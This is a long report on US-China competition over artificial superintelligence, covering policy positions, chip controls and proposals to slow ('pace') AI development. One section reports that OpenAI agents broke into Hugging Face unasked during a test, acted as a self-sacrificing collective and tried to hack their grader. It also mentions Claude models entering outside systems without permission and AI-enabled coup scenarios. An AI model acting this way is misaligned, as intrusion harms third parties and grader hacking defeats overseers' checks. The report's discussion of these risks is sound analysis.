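# Competition between the United States and rival states over artificial superintelligence

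## What the competition is about, who the rivals are and how it began

The United States and China are the two countries able to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other's progress as a matter of national power. American officials and technology executives often call this rivalry a race, and many of them say the finishing line is AI that far surpasses people. They disagree about what the United States should do, and some analysts doubt that the two countries are pursuing the same goal.

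### The terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including chip design, military strategy and diplomacy. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI that can do about the full range of cognitive work that people do. Such a system could join a firm as a remote employee, keep the accounts one week and draft contracts the next, about as well as a competent person. The English term suggests destiny in a way the Chinese one does not. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that the Chinese phrase translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". American and Chinese officials who say they want AGI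 may therefore mean rather different things.

Arguments about the rivalry easily shift from AGI to superintelligence because the first could lead to the second. Cognitive work includes AI research, and once AI can do that research, it can produce more capable AI, which then does the research better. This loop is known as *recursive self-improvement*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that it could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If that is roughly right, the state that reaches AGI first might reach superintelligence soon afterwards, though shortages of chips, electricity or experimental data could make the gap much longer.

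A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is now obsolete. *Compute* is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The same hall of chips can spend three months training a new model or running thousands of copies of a finished one. Compute is also the ingredient of AI development that governments find easiest to restrict, because customs officers can stop shipments of chips but not the spread of ideas.

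The *lead* is the number of months the follower would need to reach what the leader can do now. If a Chinese laboratory will need until June to match what the best American model does in December, the American lead is six months. Measuring the lead in months can mislead, because it does not measure how much the leader can do that the follower cannot. When progress speeds up, a six-month lead represents a larger difference in capability, so a country's practical advantage could double while its lead in months stayed the same.

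"Superintelligence" now has two meanings in American usage. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The change applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to old rules, contracts and grants, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. In the meantime the order uses the definition of AI already in US law, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.

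Usage has been inconsistent since. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on a single State Department web page, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A federal promise of leadership in "Super Intelligence" may therefore refer to something as ordinary as office software. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" only in the strict sense.

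### The rivals

In the United States, private companies build the frontier models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's laboratory, now owned by SpaceX). Nvidia designs the chips that much of the industry uses. Executives from all these companies met Trump on the day he signed the renaming order. He then announced a Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, in which the companies promise internal controls and outside audits of their models. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty in it for companies that break their promises.

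In a June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to burden it with regulation. He also concedes that advanced AI brings new national security problems, which agencies must handle together.

These actors want different things from the rivalry, and most have a financial stake in it. Anthropic has pressed for tighter limits on chip exports to China, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, calls the export controls "misguided". Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which has sold AI services to the Pentagon. The critics also have funders. Transformer, which documents many of these ties, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that under its earlier name financed think tanks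 close to the Biden administration's chip policy and once gave OpenAI $30 million. These interests don't determine who is right, but they are a reason to consider whether each argument holds up apart from its sponsor.

China's best-known laboratories include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, and the heads of all three have said they are pursuing AGI. Their best models trail the American ones by some months, and they have had far less money to spend. Zhipu raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock market listing, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The State Council, which is China's cabinet, and the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, oversee the laboratories. The commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed every industry over decades but did not win a war for any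 country simply because it had them first. Western analysts disagree about whether that comparison reflects what Beijing really wants.

Russia and the middle powers have no frontier AI laboratory, but each has something that the United States and China cannot ignore. Russia has a nuclear arsenal on the scale of the American one. An American bid for overwhelming superiority would threaten Russia as much as China, and Russia has less to lose from disrupting it because it has no prospect of winning the contest itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, South Korean firms supply much of the memory used with them, and Japanese firms provide materials and tools. American restrictions on China have gaps wherever these suppliers do not join them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia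 offer land, electricity and capital for large data centres. Hosting one gives a government some say over who uses its chips, but also some risk that an enemy will target it.

### How the competition began

The idea that one AI project could gain a decisive lead came before the rivalry. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if AI improved fast enough, a single project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all others. Members of an online reading group led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014) disagreed about whether history offered a precedent. One proposed the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1945. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from worse losses in 1941 and 1942 than a handful of bombs could have inflicted.

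In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began with that plan, according to Transformer. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared and asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. Over the following two years, the belief spread among American policymakers that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a permanent advantage. This belief applied Bostrom's idea of a first mover to countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published its best-known version in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of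 his *Situational Awareness*, argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage and that the United States "must win". He soon launched an investment fund that holds shares in energy, chip and data centre companies.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot bind it, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Until the recommendation, the idea of a similar programme for AGI had been discussed mostly in laboratories and think tanks rather than in official documents.

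On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. Trump returned to office the same day and revoked Biden's order on AI safety. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, took R1 as proof that the race was close and that American companies needed fewer rules. On 21 January, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War".

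The administration's *AI Action Plan* followed in July 2025. Its opening sentence places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. In the plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" wins because it will set the world's standards, and Sacks described victory as a world that runs on American technology. Aschenbrenner had a different kind of dominance in mind. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. In Washington, "race" can therefore mean either a competition for customers, in which a country can be somewhat ahead or behind for decades, or a competition to cross a threshold first. Much confusion comes from quoting evidence about the first as though it applied to the second.

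Events in 2026 made the second contest harder to dismiss. On 5 November METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, reported that models inside Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, and attributed most of the change to AI agents that helped with the research. Anthropic withheld much of the supporting detail, partly to avoid giving rivals a guide to going faster, so the finding is hard to check from outside. Two forecasting groups still revised their predictions because of it, and one, Sentinel, now expects superhuman AI around 2028. The mood among executives also shifted. Wang, who had since become Meta's chief AI officer, had moved some way from his advertisement of January 2025. Giella reported that he wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without constraint.

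### Five views and the questions between them

There are five broad positions in the American debate over the rivalry. The first is to reach superintelligence before China and stay ahead. The second is also to gain a lead, but to use part of it to slow down and work on safety. The third is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for superintelligence, so that nobody tries. The fourth is for the United States and its rivals to agree to halt before anyone reaches superintelligence. The fifth is that China is not racing towards superintelligence and Washington should stop acting as if it were. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the article in Transformer, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because believing in it could bring it about.

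People who hold these views mostly agree that AI is becoming very powerful. They disagree on five narrower questions, beginning with whether the first state to reach superintelligence would dominate the others. The case for winning the race relies heavily on the assumption that it would. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how either side might gain or lose power as AGI arrives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further and argue that expecting an overwhelming, lasting advantage is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race.

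The next questions are how large the American lead is and whether chip restrictions can preserve it. A country with a three-month lead can't delay six months for safety work without falling behind. A related question is how quickly a lead shrinks when rivals copy a model, steal it, or download one that is nearly as good.

The fourth question is whether racing makes people more likely to lose control of the AI they build. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, predicts that the contest between the United States and China will intensify as AGI comes closer, which would make this question more important. If racing does increase the risk, the United States could win and still suffer a disaster.

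The last question is whether the American and Chinese governments could reach an agreement and each check that the other was keeping it. A mutual halt depends entirely on this. The other views depend on it more than their holders tend to admit, because the usual argument for racing is that China would not stop if America did.

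## The case for getting there first and staying ahead

Most people who want the United States to win the race rely on some version of the same argument:

1. AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies will arrive within a few years.
2. It will give military and political power to the countries that have the best of it.
3. An authoritarian government would use that power to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
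4. China is the only authoritarian state with laboratories near the frontier.
5. The United States and its allies must therefore build a large lead over China and keep it.

The conclusion also assumes that Americans would use a large lead well and that seeking it would not provoke the conflict advocates want to avoid. Advocates discuss these assumptions less often.

### Anthropic's two futures

The fullest recent statement of the argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026. The company expects "transformative" AI by 2028 and describes it as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that another year or two of the current trend will probably be enough to produce it.

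Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That is impressive, but AI is unusually well suited to finding bugs because a program can quickly confirm whether a suspected flaw is real. Other observers are less sure about the timing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

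To illustrate the military advantage, Amodei imagines 100 million AI geniuses, with ten million each assigned to strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He suggests that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Anthropic adds that armed forces could field a new AI capability within weeks, whereas a new aircraft takes years.

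The argument about repression is that dictators need police, censors and informers to carry out orders, and some of them refuse. AI could do much of their work, which would remove one of the oldest limits on tyranny. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

The claim about coercion abroad needs separate evidence, because repression at home does not necessarily mean that a government will attack its neighbours. Anthropic points to Chinese state hacking, sales of surveillance technology to other autocrats, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Much of this would be true of any great power with a modern army. The case that Beijing would use powerful AI against its own citizens is considerably stronger than the case that it would use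 AI for conquest.

Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028. In the good one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. China does not gain the abilities that American laboratories achieve in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to write the rules for AI. In the bad one, Chinese laboratories are only a few months behind because they have smuggled chips, rented them overseas and copied American models. China adopts its slightly weaker models faster in its economy and army, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI services across poorer countries.

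In the bad scenario, American models are still the best, but China gains ground through adoption and price. This is why Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI disrupts its economy. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important because better models help on the other fronts. It says little about resilience, although a country with mass unemployment and a bitterly divided public might struggle to use any lead it had.

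Anthropic calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and expects an early lead to reinforce itself, as better AI speeds up research and attracts allies. It also cautions that calling the competition a "race" can falsely imply a finish line, but if leads do compound this way, the competition might have something close to one.

### Why the lead should be large

Anthropic wants a large lead partly for safety, though a small one might be enough to keep the best models from Beijing. When Chinese competitors are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak,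 a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Those results concern misuse by customers, so they are weak evidence about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. They also do not show whether American companies would become more careful if they were further ahead of China, since the companies would still be competing with one another.

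Anthropic's other reason is that it expects Beijing to negotiate more seriously with a country that is far ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim on the day the paper came out, while American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing. He said China was interested because the United States was in the lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). But this is a single episode, described by an American official, and Mythos may have alarmed Beijing enough to talk regardless of the size of the gap. A much larger lead could also make agreement harder, because China would have little reason to accept limits that kept it in second place.

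Anthropic asks Washington to close the gaps in chip controls, punish companies that copy American models, and promote American AI abroad. All three would help Anthropic's business, and the company sold shares to the public six months after publishing the paper. Amodei also wants mandatory safety testing, which would cost Anthropic money, though a large company can afford it more easily than a small competitor.

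### Aschenbrenner's forecasts, two years on

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) makes a bolder version of the case, comparing a lead in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. He even expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The Gulf War is a poor guide to a contest between nuclear powers, however, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had bombed it for more than five weeks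 before the ground war.

Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to have a large lead so that it could pause for safety work at a dangerous moment without falling behind. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful" because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

Some of his forecasts have held up well. He expected AGI by 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, after AI had begun to automate AI research. Neither has arrived, but the automation has started roughly on his schedule. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

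Aschenbrenner has so far been wrong about Chinese hardware. He thought China could make enough chips with an older manufacturing process and then outbuild the United States, but Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He worried that spies would steal the key algorithms or the models themselves, while Anthropic mostly complains about a cheaper method, in which Chinese laboratories train their models on the answers of American models. Aschenbrenner also predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but private companies still build the frontier models.

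He has a financial stake in the forecast, which gives him a reason to promote it but also suggests that he believes it. A course page from Aalborg University puts his investment fund at more than $1.5 billion.

### The government's version

The Trump administration wants the same lead for somewhat different reasons. In the opening pages of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) reported that the administration also compares the contest to the space race. That comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the Soviet Union remained a superpower for another two decades after losing the race to the Moon.

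Bessent has described the stakes in both ways. In April 2026 he said that if America doesn't win in AI, "then it's game over", according to the Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that in June he told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Yet the prepared text of that speech, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, lists AI alongside shipbuilding, critical minerals and pharmaceuticals as industries in which America must lead, and no one thinks that coming second in shipbuilding would be a final defeat.

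The administration differs from Anthropic most clearly on domestic regulation. In its Action Plan, the administration told agencies to review existing AI rules and revoke any that might impede innovation, according to GRIP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*. Amodei wants a regulator modelled on the one for aviation. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block a release.

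The disagreement became public in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about it the next day, he said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Nine days later, he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

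Trump believed the United States had a lead and treated it as a reason to keep going, which is some evidence against the claim that a lead makes caution easier. Anthropic could answer that American models are only several months ahead, and that a president with a two-year lead would feel freer to slow down. That is possible, but a government whose goal is the lead itself may never decide that the time is right to give up part of it.

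Washington and Anthropic also disagree about which countries should get American AI. The Action Plan offers American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted in Axios, *White House releases AI action plan*, 2025). Anthropic supports exports too, but Amodei criticises the instinct to spread American technology everywhere as though AI were another telecoms product. He proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and renounce AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met its standards. A Gulf monarchy might therefore qualify easily for the government's alliance but have to change how it polices its citizens before it could join Amodei's coalition.

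Trump also has a personal financial interest. His accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of Meta shares in August 2026, according to Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026).

### Lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that "leading in AI" could mean many different things. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and a new release could reverse their positions on a benchmark within a month. A better model also does not produce drones by itself, because someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. Bauschard would rather ask what one country could do to the other that it couldn't do before.

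Anthropic makes a good case that a lead in AI matters for cyberattacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, Beijing could have found and exploited flaws in American infrastructure before American defenders knew about them, so even a few months could matter a great deal. The link between a better model and military superiority is much looser for weapons that a country has to manufacture in large numbers, unless AI also transforms manufacturing. Anthropic sets the same target, a lead of 12 to 24 months, for both cases, which makes it hard to judge whether the target is too high or too low.

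Bauschard also finds Amodei's warnings inconsistent. Amodei fears that advanced AI could escape human control, but he assumes that the same AI in China would obey the Communist Party. Amodei does say that Chinese projects would also risk losing control. Still, if that risk is high, getting there first is worth less to either country.

### How an American lead looks from elsewhere

Americans who fear Chinese dominance should expect people in China and many other countries to fear American dominance. Anthropic says an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. That advantage would also leave other states with few ways to deter the United States. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, a prospect that would worry Chinese generals at least as much as it encourages American ones. Bauschard warns that a growing American lead might convince Beijing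 to act before it loses the chance.

Aschenbrenner answers that he does not trust anyone's values, including his own country's, and that democracies are better at correcting their mistakes. Amodei adds that his coalition would welcome new members and might eventually include the whole world. These are real differences from one-party rule. But American voters hold their government to account for what it does to Americans, and have often cared much less about what it does to foreigners. The Indian or Brazilian government would want protection that did not depend on the next American election. Amodei's coalition could offer this if its members had a say over how the United States used its most powerful systems, but he leaves each state with full authority over its own affairs.

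### Abuse at home

The argument that dictators need people applies to the United States too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required many helpers, and that AI could replace them. A head of state could have military AI built to obey him personally. Someone inside a laboratory could build secret loyalties into models before the government adopted them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

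A national lead does not have to produce that kind of monopoly. Several American companies are near the frontier and can check one another. The danger would grow if Washington merged them into one project, or if one company pulled far ahead. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that hacking abilities like those of Mythos will spread quickly, so that ever smaller groups could cause disruption at a critical moment. If abilities spread that fast, no American faction could keep a monopoly for long, but the United States would also struggle to keep a two-year lead over China.

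Some critics think the risk is already visible. Steven Cash argues in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (2026) that Trump presents himself as the one person fit to govern AI. The usual reply is that American courts, elections and newspapers can still stop a president, while China has no independent equivalents. These institutions make abuse less likely in the United States, but the coup argument is that AI could let a leader get around them.

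Amodei says that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and put those deployed abroad under the oversight of courts and legislatures as well as commanders. He would stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk to analyse it with AI. He would also give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own. Congress could pass all of this without waiting for a larger lead over China. It would be wise not to wait, because once a president or a company has AI that nobody else can match, they will have much less reason to accept the limits.

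## The case for spending part of the lead on safety

A country that is ahead in AI can use some of its lead to work on safety. If American laboratories are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, they could in principle give up to eight months to safety work without falling behind. Supporters of this approach want the United States to stay ahead, but they think the leader should slow down when its AI becomes dangerous, by no more than its lead. Their best-known advocate is again Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

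### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei used to be warier of slowing down. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed. He also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

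In 2026, a security incident at OpenAI and the speed-up in AI research changed his view. Research sped up as AI took over more of the work, and he fears it could advance faster than people can understand and control the results.

During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei writes that the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", that some sacrificed themselves for the group, and that they tried to hack the system grading them. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months during training, and that the company noticed only after the break-in.

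The incident did little damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally disobedient but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The timing is his own guess. There have been other such failures. Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

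Amodei believes that an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Amodei's company, Anthropic, gives reason to doubt that this is enough. He wrote in September that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) also quotes his personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

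### Three steps and a limit

Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with evaluators.

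The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, Stephen Downes recalls Anthropic's earlier argument that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front. A shared limit would avoid that, but the companies would first have to decide what to limit. Leicht and Singer (2026) list several candidates in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, including model capabilities and the share of compute used to develop new models. They also warn that if a single major developer refused to join, almost as much risk could remain as before.

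The third step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is keeping it.

Until that happens, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, in Bauschard's account of the essay. If they slow by more, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore combines pacing with the tighter chip controls Anthropic was already asking for, including a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. If these measures slow China, American companies can slow down for longer without losing their lead.

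### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed until the leader slows to a fraction r of that speed. Each month, the follower then makes one month of progress and the leader makes r months, so the gap shrinks by 1 − r months. The lead is gone after L/(1 − r) months.

In that time the leader has made rL/(1 − r) months' worth of progress. Subtracting this from the time that has passed gives the extra time for safety work, which is always L. With an eight-month lead, the results are as follows:

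| Leader's speed | Months until the lead is gone | Months' worth of progress the leader makes | Extra months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt (r = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Half speed (r = 0.5) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Three-quarter speed (r = 0.75) | 32 | 24 | 8 |

Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't provide more time for safety work. Gaining the full eight months would also use up the whole lead, so a government that wanted to stay two months ahead of China would have only six months for that work.

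The leader can choose when to spend its lead on safety. If it does so early, researchers will be working with weaker models, which may not show the problems that matter most. Waiting lets them study the systems they actually fear, but the leader has to recognise the dangerous moment and still be ahead at that point. The writer Scott Alexander favours waiting. In his "Plan C", careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then work on its safety until less careful competitors are about to catch up.

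Slowing down gains the leader more time if the follower depends on copying it. Let c be the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying American models. If the leader slows to a fraction r of its full speed, that share slows too, and the follower's speed drops to 1 − c + cr. The gap then shrinks by only (1 − c)(1 − r) a month, and the extra time rises from L, the length of the original lead, to L/(1 − c). If half of Chinese progress came from copying, an eight-month lead would last 32 months at half speed and give 16 extra months. If all of it did, the lead would never run out. For an eight-month lead to give the year or two that Amodei wants, c would have to be between one third and two thirds.

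Nobody has a good estimate of that share. *America First*, a Substack post that makes the copying argument for slowing down at home, calls it speculative and asks for someone to measure how much each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models. The post also suggests that companies could slow their releases much more than their internal research. This would give Chinese laboratories less to copy, but it would do little about AI that improves itself inside a laboratory, which worries Amodei most.

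American laboratories also have far more compute than Chinese ones, so their normal pace of research may be faster. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On those figures, the American laboratory could run at just over half speed indefinitely and still keep up. But an advantage that large should also make the American lead grow quickly. If the lead is not growing, Chinese laboratories must be making up the difference, perhaps by copying.

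The most practical difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. If Washington slowed to half speed believing its lead was eight months when it was really four, it would fall behind after eight months instead of sixteen. This calculation also assumes steady progress, but a follower might suddenly speed up once AI could do most of its research.

### From an essay to a draft law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

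1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block dangerous training and internal use as well as public releases.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
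5. The government would pace the frontier itself, for example by blocking models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is the most specific measure for slowing recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks. Investors did not seem to mind, as the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

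They may have been right not to worry. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how long each measure would delay AI progress. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The pretraining delay would slow progress by only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

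These are middle values from a very uncertain model. The estimate for the legal waiting period generously assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the values suggest that the waiting period would use up only part of an eight-month lead. Congress could pass it without coming close to the limit that Amodei says China imposes.

Amodei also wrote in Part 2 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later he said he would support a pause, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). This suggests that he objects less to a pause itself than to a unilateral one, but it commits him to very little for now because the methods for verifying a global freeze are still immature.

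### Support, rejection and antitrust

The industry's first response was surprisingly warm. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, and Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI research. The main dissenter was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chip sales a slowdown might reduce. He had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*).

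*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He does not oppose every restriction, since his government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June.

Beijing also responded critically. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and its commerce ministry took the plan as proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. He has a point, because under the current plan China would accept tighter chip controls now in return for a possible agreement later. Leicht and Singer think Beijing may become more interested if Chinese companies find similar dangers in their own models.

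Antitrust law also makes it difficult for American companies to coordinate, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but David Sacks rejected the idea. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

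On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the executives' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. A signed limit on training would be much stronger evidence of a conspiracy than several executives praising the same essay, so the suit gives their lawyers a reason to keep them from signing one. If Congress limited the pace of AI development, the companies would avoid most of this problem because they would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

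### The White House Accord

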